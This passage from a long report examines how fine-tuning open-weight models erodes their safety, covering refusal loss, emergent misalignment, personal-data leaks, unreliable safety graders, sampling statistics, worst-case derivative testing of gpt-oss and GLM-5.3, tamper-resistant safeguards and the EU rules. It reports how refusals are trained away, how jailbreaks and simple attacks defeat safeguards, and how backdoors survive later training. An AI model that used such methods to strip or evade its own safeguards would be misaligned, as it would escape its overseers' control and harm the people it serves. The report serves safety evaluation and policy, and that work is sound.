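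The exact figures warrant caution because each comes from a single run with one training recipe. Qwen's change of 0.3 points on code therefore means very little. A model could also get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. And an average of seven tests can hide large differences between them. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

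*SafeGene* (2026) found a much smaller average effect across five families of models. Harmful requests succeeded 32.21% of the time before fine-tuning and 39.91% afterwards. Because the models already complied with nearly a third of these requests, fine-tuning had fewer refusals to remove.

### Medical and financial models

In one case study, which closely resembles the medical firm's plan, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench and from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench, and it began to explain how to synthesise illegal substances. Its score on medical exam questions changed little, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a firm that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

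Published medical models vary widely in safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested models on ten categories of high-risk medical question and compared each fine-tune with the general model it came from. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time, while UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune of it, did so 61.2% of the time. On a second measure, whether a harmful reply is detailed enough to act on, the rate rose from 1.5% to 47.5%. Another medical fine-tune of the same base model gave unsafe responses only 4.8% of the time. Both fine-tunes were trained on medical material, so the subject alone cannot explain the difference. The study suggests that the difference depends partly on what the training rewarded.

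*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), however, tested models as controllers for care robots and found UltraMedical consistently safer than its general counterpart. Three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than theirs, and the effect for Google's MedGemma depended on the model's size. Overall, medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit. The two studies may have used different versions of UltraMedical. They also set very different tasks, and a model that handles instructions to a robot safely may still give a patient dangerous advice. Khan and colleagues found the same sort of contradiction across their 100 models.

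In finance, Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that tried to draw it into unlawful discrimination, the rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of replies that justified a decision by a characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The general requests did not reveal this decline. But the base model already did badly on the discrimination prompts, and the percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts. If that was the number, refusals fell by only two, and the rise in discriminatory justifications from 16 replies to 23 is better evidence that the model's behaviour worsened.

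Drift isn't limited to refusals. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a study of how to choose fine-tuning data, examined side effects in four settings. Training on code made a model better at Python but increased its stereotype bias. Training on medical questions improved its exam results but made it less truthful on a general test, with every standard data-selection method the researchers tried. Most of the examples that helped with medicine also affected the other behaviours, so filtering them out lost some medical accuracy. In the third setting, the side effects were again mostly bad. In the fourth, fine-tuning improved the behaviour the researchers were monitoring, so a new review of a derivative can find improvements as well as problems.

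### Languages and personal data

Most of these tests are in English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* translated harmless training data into nine other languages and fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on it. In some settings the models complied with harmful requests four times as often as before. The outcome depended on the model and on the languages of the training data and the test. Changes in general capability did not predict changes in safety.

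The study also found that training in a language other than English often changed the models' internal representations less than training in English did, yet these smaller changes could still make a model comply too readily or refuse too much. That counts against using the size of a change to measure its risk, and it fits the geometric account better, in which the direction of a change matters more than its size. Excessive refusal would also be a safety problem for the medical firm, because a doctor who asks what dose of a drug is lethal usually needs the answer to protect a patient. If the firm served Spanish-speaking clinics but tested only in English, it could miss either excessive compliance or excessive refusal.

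Personal information in the training data can make drift worse and introduce a risk the base model didn't have. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. They used one version of the data without personal information, one with it, and one with it and the speakers' roles swapped.

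Before fine-tuning, the models strongly refused an average of 42.6% of harmful prompts, and afterwards less than 10%. The decline was largest when the training data included personal information. In those runs, more than 10% of responses were both harmful and leaked personal details. The models leaked these details even in reply to philosophical questions unrelated to bookings. Swapping the speakers' roles reduced the leaks somewhat but didn't reliably restore refusals.

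Reviewing the base model could not have revealed these leaks, because it had never seen the customers' details. The same would be true of patients' names in the medical firm's dialogue. Choudhari and Singh recommend thoroughly removing personal information as a safety measure, beyond any legal duty to do so. But in their experiment, harmless domain training degraded refusals generally, so a firm that cleaned its data carefully would still need to test for drift.

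### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Nearly all the datasets so far were harmless, or at least not deliberately harmful. Betley and colleagues studied data that falls between harmless and openly harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), they fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful responses to innocent questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

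The drift that Qi and colleagues found, in which a model loses its refusals, causes harm mainly when someone asks for something harmful, whereas a model with emergent misalignment may offer harmful ideas to a user who asked an ordinary question. Tests that consist of dangerous requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment, so a review of such a model should also include everyday questions.

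In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval found misalignment in Gemma3-4B, a model that accepts images as well as text, after training it on narrow sets of harmful data. The misalignment grew steadily with the adapter's rank, which sets how many new weights the training can adjust. At the highest rank they reported, the model's misalignment score was 70.71 in tests that included images and 41.19 in text-only tests. Text-only tests may therefore badly underestimate the problem in a model that also accepts images.

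Training on bad medical advice can have similar effects. Springer and colleagues included a dataset of such advice among the seven in their experiment, and classed it as "seemingly benign" because it contains no openly harmful requests. Full fine-tuning on it raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.86, close to the 3.98 from training on openly harmful examples. Llama's score rose from 1.11 to 3.65. The test requests weren't about medicine, so training on bad advice in one field had weakened refusals in others.

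The medical firm's 100 million tokens of dialogue almost certainly contain some mistaken advice, which a search for dangerous requests would not find. But the experimental dataset consisted entirely of bad advice, so the result doesn't show how much damage a small proportion of errors would do.

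## Why repeating the base model's review does not cover a derivative

Suppose a clinic has heard about safety drift and asks the medical firm for reassurance. The firm hires an independent laboratory, which repeats the developer's safety tests on the original 70-billion-parameter model and gets the same results. The laboratory ran the tests properly, but on a different checkpoint from the one the clinic will use.

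### What a review establishes

One can write the result of a review as R(w, T, c). Here w stands for the weights, T for the tests (including the prompts, settings and graders) and c for the context of use, meaning who will use the model and for what. For simplicity, let R be a single number, such as the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. The developer measured R(w₀, T₀, c₀) on the base model. The clinic needs R(w₁, T₁, c₁), which describes the fine-tuned weights on tests suited to a clinic. The gap between them is the sum of two differences:

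R(w₁, T₁, c₁) − R(w₀, T₀, c₀) = [R(w₁, T₀, c₀) − R(w₀, T₀, c₀)] + [R(w₁, T₁, c₁) − R(w₁, T₀, c₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the weights, and the second is the effect of changing the tests and the use. Repeating the developer's tests on the base model only measures R(w₀, T₀, c₀) again. This makes the developer's figure more trustworthy, but both brackets remain unknown however many times the laboratory repeats the tests.

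The base model's result would be more useful if someone knew a limit on the first bracket, meaning a number B such that

|R(w₁, T, c) − R(w₀, T, c)| ≤ B

for every change that people ordinarily make to the weights. If the base model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the clinic will accept 90%, then a B of 5 points would be enough, at least on those tests. For an exact copy with the same hash, in the same configuration, B is zero. For fine-tuned models, any B that fits the evidence is too large to be useful. Harmless training on code cut one model's refusal rate by 64.5 points in the experiments by Seth and colleagues. If B is 64.5, a base model that refuses 95% of requests guarantees only that its derivative refuses at least 30.5%.

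### The search for a narrower limit

The medical firm does not need a limit that covers all fine-tuning. One that covered small changes, or medical training, would do.

A limit for small changes is hard to find because fine-tuning does not move the weights at random. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps, so even a very short training run could do damage.

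The firm could instead limit how far the model's replies move from the base model's. A common measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability. Under Springer and colleagues' assumptions, the loss of safety equals the KL divergence on safety-related prompts, and those prompts may differ greatly from the ones in the training data. The model could therefore answer patients almost exactly as before and still respond differently to someone who asks for a poison. To measure the divergence on dangerous requests, the firm would have to run the derivative on them, which would mean testing the derivative itself.

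Knowing the subject of the fine-tuning does not help much in predicting how safety will change either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts, and the medical version broke safety rules less often in only seven of the pairs. Among the 100 models in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, some also became safer and others less safe. Seth and colleagues conclude that developers should measure the change in each checkpoint they deploy rather than infer it from the subject of the training.

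A safety review of another derivative of the same base model may not help. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) recorded which questions models changed their answers on when a user pressed them to. These questions differed between models trained from the same raw model. The best predictor of a released model's pattern was its own previous checkpoint. A sibling was a much worse predictor, and the raw model was usually the worst. This is mildly encouraging for the medical firm, since a lightly trained derivative may resemble its immediate parent. But the derivative could still differ in important ways, since light training has sometimes removed most of a model's refusals.

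These results mean that an ordinary review of the base model does not establish a limit. One might still exist for some narrow, well-studied fine-tuning recipe, or a developer could establish one by fine-tuning its own model before release.

### Running the original tests on the derivative

The laboratory could instead run the developer's tests on the firm's checkpoint. This would measure R(w₁, T₀, c₀), so the laboratory would not have to guess the first bracket. These tests would have caught most of the lost refusals in Seth and colleagues' experiments.

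Repeating the base model's review can miss problems specific to a derivative's use, because the developer designed its tests for a general-purpose assistant. In Seth and colleagues' lending case, general tests showed only a small decline while discriminatory answers became much more common. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medical fine-tune of it. The fine-tune did worse on all six measures of clinical safety, including how it handled contradictory information and whether it treated demographic groups alike. A test made up of requests for bombs and malware would measure none of these, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

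### Incoherent answers and unreliable graders

Even for refusals, the original tests may not work properly on a derivative. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. For each model and dataset, they used four adapter settings and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data), producing 400 in all. They then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions from four collections. Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, graded the replies.

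The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard marked unsafe. The result for each dataset comes from the checkpoint that was most accurate at the new task, because a firm would probably choose that one.

| Training data | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
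| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The two highest figures are misleading. The Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science had learned to reply with a single letter, and often did so even to questions about something dangerous. Llama Guard classed many of these letters as unsafe. When the researchers asked a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, it replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked that as unsafe too.

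A reviewer who trusted these scores might reject a model for the wrong reason, but answering "C" to everything isn't evidence that a model is safe, either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite research in which harmful requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions got past models' refusals, and a model built to choose letters is likely to receive questions in that form. They suggest rewriting the safety prompts to match the format of the new task. They also recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, because high perplexity may mean the replies are gibberish.

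The safety result also depended on which questions were asked. After training on mathematics, Llama-8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on one set of questions and more on another.

Adding another grader can catch some of these errors. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) checked a grader that judges whether the text looks unsafe against one that judges whether the reply carries out the harmful request. Two graders may still not be enough for the medical firm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) found that language models were fairly reliable at spotting overt harm such as violence but unreliable at judging advice in regulated fields such as finance. Medical advice is probably hard for them to judge too, so the firm would want clinicians to read at least a sample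 of the replies.

### Variation between training runs

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured how much safety scores vary when nothing important has changed. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each dataset. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, which control chance elements of training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. This gave them 100 checkpoints, and they got another 50 by training Llama on its own answers to the same questions. They tested the checkpoints on 440 harmful requests and scored each one by the share it fulfilled.

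Fine-tuning on the original datasets raised this share substantially in every case, so the overall finding is robust, but the size of the increase varied between runs. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Repeated tests of a single checkpoint also gave different scores, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one checkpoint rebuked the user in one test and produced racist abuse in another.

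Because of this variation, a review covers a particular checkpoint, not the training recipe that produced it. If the medical firm retrains its model with the same data and settings, it has a new checkpoint to test.

Training Llama on its own answers did far less damage than training it on the original answers. The content of the data evidently mattered more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. This is another reason to doubt that a limit could be based on the training method alone.

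The effect of longer training is less clear. In this study, the share of fulfilled requests rose or stayed level as training continued, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose at first and then fell. The disagreement may be partly due to how the studies graded responses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tried the grader from the earlier study, which measures compliance rather than harm, so a model can score higher on it while giving mostly harmless answers. For Llama-1B trained on Alpaca, compliance rose overall between the first and fifth epochs while harmfulness, as measured by Llama Guard, fell.

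### How many prompts a comparison needs

Small tests add sampling error to all this. Suppose the laboratory sends 200 harmful requests to the base model, which refuses 95%, and 200 to the derivative, which refuses 90%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from all the questions a tester might have asked. On that basis, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

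√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.1 to 10.1 points. The drop is barely distinguishable from chance, but it could also be twice as large as it looks.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 95% to 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 432

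prompts for each model. A 90% chance requires about 578. With only 200, the laboratory would miss a real drop of this size slightly more than half the time. Smaller drops require far larger tests, and detecting a fall from 95% to 94% would take about 8,200 prompts per model.

Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Suppose that, among the 200 requests, the derivative complies with ten that the base model refused, and the two models otherwise behave identically. The standard error of the difference falls to about 1.5 points, so the five-point drop in refusals is clearly more than chance. If the models differed only in this direction, about 150 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. If the derivative also refused some requests that the base model accepted, the test would need more prompts. For this analysis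 the laboratory needs the base model's reply to each prompt, not just the developer's published percentage, so it may have to run the base model again as a control.

The laboratory can also ask each question several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

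All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. Many safety tests contain several versions of the same request, which provide less information than the same number of unrelated requests. On one real test, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. If the 2.6 points here were too small by the same proportion, the correct figure would be between 4.4 and 6.6 points.

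A small test can easily find "no significant difference", and a seller may be tempted to report that result. To show that a derivative is about as safe as its base model, the laboratory should choose the largest acceptable drop before testing, then check that the whole confidence interval for the drop stays below that limit. If the clinic would tolerate a drop of 3 points, the 200-prompt test above does not come close to showing that the derivative is acceptable.

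### What carries over from the base model

Some findings about the base model remain useful. The table covers ordinary fine-tuning, which keeps the model's structure and either continues training its weights or adds an adapter.

| Finding about the base model | Does it carry over? | What to check in the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens | Yes | Whether the modifier altered either |
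| Sources of the original training data | Yes, but the record is incomplete | What data the modifier added |
| Licence terms | Yes | Whether the new page states them correctly |
| Knowledge and general skills | Mostly | Skills that the new use depends on |
| Memorised text and hidden flaws | Often | Whether the known flaw is still present |
| Refusals | No | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound alarming |
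| Calibration | No | Whether its confidence matches its accuracy |
| Behaviour in the new domain | No | Realistic tasks from that domain |

*Inherited Weights* (2026) argues that models acquire most of their knowledge in the original training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches format. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar conclusion from 2023, that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over them. This gives the medical firm some grounds for relying on the developer's cyberattack tests, since clinical dialogue is unlikely to teach a model to write malware. The argument is weaker for a firm that trains its model on security reports.

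Individual facts can still disappear. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to match terms from a catalogue of gene functions to their code numbers. The model could already give 43 of the codes correctly, but it got 24 of them wrong during the training. This was about 90% less likely to happen with terms in the training data than with terms left out of it. Similar-looking codes are probably easy to confuse, so forgetting may be worse here than usual. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that a model's original knowledge stayed fairly stable through four kinds of fine-tuning, though it tested GPT-2 XL, which is small and old. A medical firm should at least retest facts such as drug doses and interactions, where one error could hurt someone.

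A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration matters if the firm's software shows an answer only when the model is, say, 90% confident. Instruction training makes calibration worse, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested twelve ways of scoring confidence on six models and three datasets, and found that calibration could change substantially with fine-tuning, and even from one epoch to the next. A threshold that worked for the base model may therefore let through too many wrong answers from the derivative.

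### When to test the base model again

Problems found in a base model tend to carry over to its derivatives more reliably than clean results do. *Inherited Weights* notes that models can reveal text they memorised in training and that backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, can survive later training. A backdoor found in a base model therefore gives everyone who uses a derivative reason to look for it, but even if a search of the base model finds none, whoever modified the model could have added one.

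For this reason, testing the base model again makes sense when researchers develop a new test or discover a new kind of flaw. Running a test once on IBM's Granite 3.1 takes far less work than running it on each of the model's 146 descendants, and the makers of those descendants would know what to test for if the result was bad. Some descendants may be free of the flaw because their own training removed it or a merge diluted it.

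A good result is less informative, but it can help reviewers decide which models to test first. If Granite passed a new test of dangerous biological knowledge, for example, a reviewer with a limited budget could reasonably start with descendants trained on biology papers and test the customer-service models later. If the new test measured refusals, a pass would give the reviewer little reason to delay testing either group.

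## Testing the worst derivative before release

Testing a base model as released doesn't show how dangerous its derivatives could be. A developer can try to find out by building dangerous derivatives itself. If even the worst one it can build would give little help to someone making a biological weapon, milder derivatives should give no more. The developer does this work once, and thousands of downstream modifiers can rely on the result. This is the best argument for inherited clearance, because it accounts for people changing the model.

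### How the argument works

Let H(w) be the score of a model with weights w on a test of some dangerous skill, and let τ be the highest score the developer will accept. The developer removes the model's refusals, then spends money, data and expertise on raising H as far as it can. Call the resulting checkpoint w*. Any derivative w that somebody else makes with no more effort should then satisfy

H(w) ≤ H(w*) + ε

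where ε allows for whatever the developer's search missed. If H(w*) + ε is below τ, all those derivatives are acceptable for that risk.

This reasoning still holds if safety drifts. The medical firm may weaken its model's refusals without noticing, but its model cannot comply with more requests than one that never refuses. Training on clinical dialogue is also unlikely to teach a model more about weapons than training on data chosen for that purpose.

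A developer that spent $1 million on its worst derivative would have spent over ten thousand times what the firm's fine-tuning costs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the firm's fine-tuning takes 6 × 70 billion × 100 million, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 29 hours, which costs around $60 at $2 an hour.

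### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The main example is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published alongside gpt-oss in August 2025. The study imagined an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers took the adversary's role, using OpenAI's own training tools. They first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe prompts, without harming its general abilities, and then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the "High" threshold there and they thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

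They compared the results with those from three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and from o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High".

In biology, the training made a large difference. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline. Testing only the released model would therefore have revealed almost nothing about how well it could answer the questions. The fine-tuned version still fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the rest. In four other tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model.

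Cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

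OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either area even after the extra training. OpenAI also examined whether the release would advance open models' abilities in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release, although they leave the final judgement to OpenAI's wider process.

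The comparison with other open models is probably cautious, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models and so underestimated their worst derivatives. The limit is looser for chemistry, because the study tested biology. The researchers also used a near-final checkpoint instead of the released one. That would be a serious flaw in a test of refusals, but it probably matters little in a test of how much a model can learn.

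### Open releases in 2026

Few developers seem to have done this kind of testing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed. Thinking Machines Lab is an exception, having run a similar test on its Inkling models in 2026. DeepSeek's policy of testing models without its server-side guardrails is a smaller step, because it doesn't change the weights.

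Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks after launching it in August 2026. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) attributes the delay to additional safety evaluation but does not mention tests of modified versions. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but unlike the training, those systems are not part of the weights that people download.

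*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the competing American developer Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in one of the study's tests, which involved building complete attacks on a known browser flaw, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. The difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

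Anthropic also made a derivative with most of the refusals removed. The computing cost about $4,400. The share of clearly harmful requests that the model refused fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, and its performance on science questions did not drop. Other people had published modified versions within days of the release.

Anthropic sells a rival product, so its conclusions deserve some suspicion. It reported that the same attacks failed against its own safeguarded models, but Vonk notes that two of the three techniques need a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. The comparison therefore partly reflects access to the model rather than the quality of its training. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reached a milder verdict. It placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks, but still called it the most cyber-capable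 open-weight model released so far.

Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its weights were released. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that capability does not immediately lead to harm, but a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used.

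GLM-5.3's derivatives cannot inherit clearance on cyberattack risk from a test of the worst derivative, because that derivative is clearly dangerous. That doesn't make every derivative a threat. A customer-service model built on GLM-5.3 gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from GLM-5.3 itself, which would still be available if the derivative were rejected. For severe misuse, the most important review is therefore the one before the base model's release, whether the result is good or bad. The main exception is a derivative whose maker adds a dangerous skill that the base model lacked.

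### How the limit weakens

GLM-5.3 is one such exception. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. In Anthropic's test of whether models can seize control of open-source programs, GLM-5.2 scored zero on 100 tasks and GLM-5.3 scored 4%, close to Mythos Preview's 6%.

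Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI did not finish assessing it until July 8, when it found cyber skills similar to those of an American model from February. Z.ai then launched GLM-5.3 on August 14. If someone had tried in June to build the most dangerous possible derivative of GLM-5.2, the result would have set a reliable upper limit on the danger only if they had matched what Z.ai was about to do. Few downstream modifiers have Z.ai's engineers or data, but the weights were available to any company that did.

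By contrast, gpt-oss hardly improved with cyber training. Wallace and colleagues suggest that it had already had so much general training that more practice on hacking puzzles added little. They also acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training dataset was fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were basic. Restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might also have helped more than the method they used.

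Even a thorough search becomes dated. If the cost of the same fine-tuning halved every year, work that cost $1 million in August 2025 would cost about $400,000 by December 2026 and $31,000 by August 2030. People who could not afford to exceed OpenAI's effort at the time might later do so easily. Better tools can also raise a model's score without changing its weights. Much of the biology improvement in gpt-oss came from web browsing and the removal of refusals, so a better research tool might help an old derivative as much as further training would.

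Merging makes effort harder to define. Averaging a model's weights with those of a specialised model fine-tuned from the same base takes almost no compute, yet it may add skills that the specialised model's developer needed a lot of compute to train. A limit on training budget would not account for this.

Comparing each release with existing open models can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If each model goes only slightly beyond the last, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the overall risk reaches a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. In cybersecurity, the rise has been quick. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

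Testers should therefore report a worst-case result with the date of the test, the effort they spent and the tools they used. It would also help if developers repeated the test on popular older models, although they could no longer withdraw one that failed.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Appendix 3.3 of that chapter requires signatories to test how well their safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks. The more a developer relies on a safeguard in deciding that a risk is acceptable, the more thorough the test has to be.

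What the developer of an open-weight model must show depends on whether its safety case relies on refusals. OpenAI argued that the biological and cyber risks of gpt-oss stayed below the company's threshold even without refusals, so its case depended very little on whether refusals survived fine-tuning. A developer that says its model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests would have to test whether those refusals survive deliberate attempts to train them away. Based on the evidence from GLM-5.3, the refusals probably would not survive.

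Appendix 3.3 calls for an assessment of the model's safeguards. A developer can meet this requirement even if the assessment finds that the safeguards fail, as long as the developer considers the failure when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter lists the ease of removing a model's guardrails as a possible source of systemic risk. But the appendix doesn't require the developer to build the most dangerous derivative it can, and attacking the safeguards is a different test from checking for accidental drift.

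### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

A developer whose worst derivative is too dangerous could try to make the model harder to modify. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) described a training method meant to keep fine-tuning from restoring dangerous knowledge or removing refusals, and reported that it was the first to withstand the study's own rigorous attacks. If such a method worked, the worst derivative could be much less dangerous than the base model's underlying knowledge would suggest.

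Qi, Wei and colleagues retested that method and an earlier one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. Small changes to the fine-tuning, even a different random seed, could defeat protection that had held in the original tests. They concluded that these defences are very hard to evaluate and that a test can easily make one look more durable than it is. They advised researchers to limit their claims to specific, well-defined attacks.

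Testing is difficult partly because attackers can keep trying, and nobody can limit their attempts once they have the weights on their own computers. Suppose each attempt to fine-tune away a safeguard has an independent 5% chance of working. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing them all fail, and may report that the safeguard is robust. An attacker who makes fifty attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

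In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out that these defences assume an attacker must train the model on harmful knowledge that it often already contains. Simpler, well-known attacks that needed no fine-tuning raised success rates against the protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across three sets of harmful requests. A developer that tested its safeguard only against fine-tuning would have missed this weakness.

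Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model looks more promising. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the original training data, and the resulting models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. That is three times the size of the medical firm's dataset, and far more dangerous material than any ordinary modifier would use. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a search tool might supply what the filter had removed. The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no effect on its biology scores compared with a similar model without that reduction.

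### Failures that have no worst case

The worst-case argument works for risks that depend on a model's capabilities. If the best-trained derivative cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen, a worse-trained one presumably can't either. Bad medical advice is different because giving it takes no skill. A developer could easily fine-tune its model to recommend a lethal dose every time, so testing the worst derivative would not set an acceptable upper limit on harm that the medical firm could rely on.

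The same applies to unlawful discrimination in lending and to leaks of customers' personal details. A developer can't rule these out by testing in advance, since they depend on data and uses it has never seen. If the medical firm had started from a model with a recent and thorough worst-case study, it could reasonably tell the clinic that its product adds no serious risk of biological or cyber attack. The clinic would still need tests of the firm's own checkpoint for evidence about drug doses, missed emergencies and patients' privacy.

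## When the law treats a modified model as a new one

The clinic needs tests of the medical firm's own checkpoint, but the law rarely requires a company to run such tests just because it fine-tuned someone else's model. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on the subject, and it regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as most large language models can. A system is the product built around a model, such as the firm's software for clinics. The provider of either is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name.

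The firm is the provider of its product. It also counts as the provider of a new model if it changed the original model enough.

### The one-third rule

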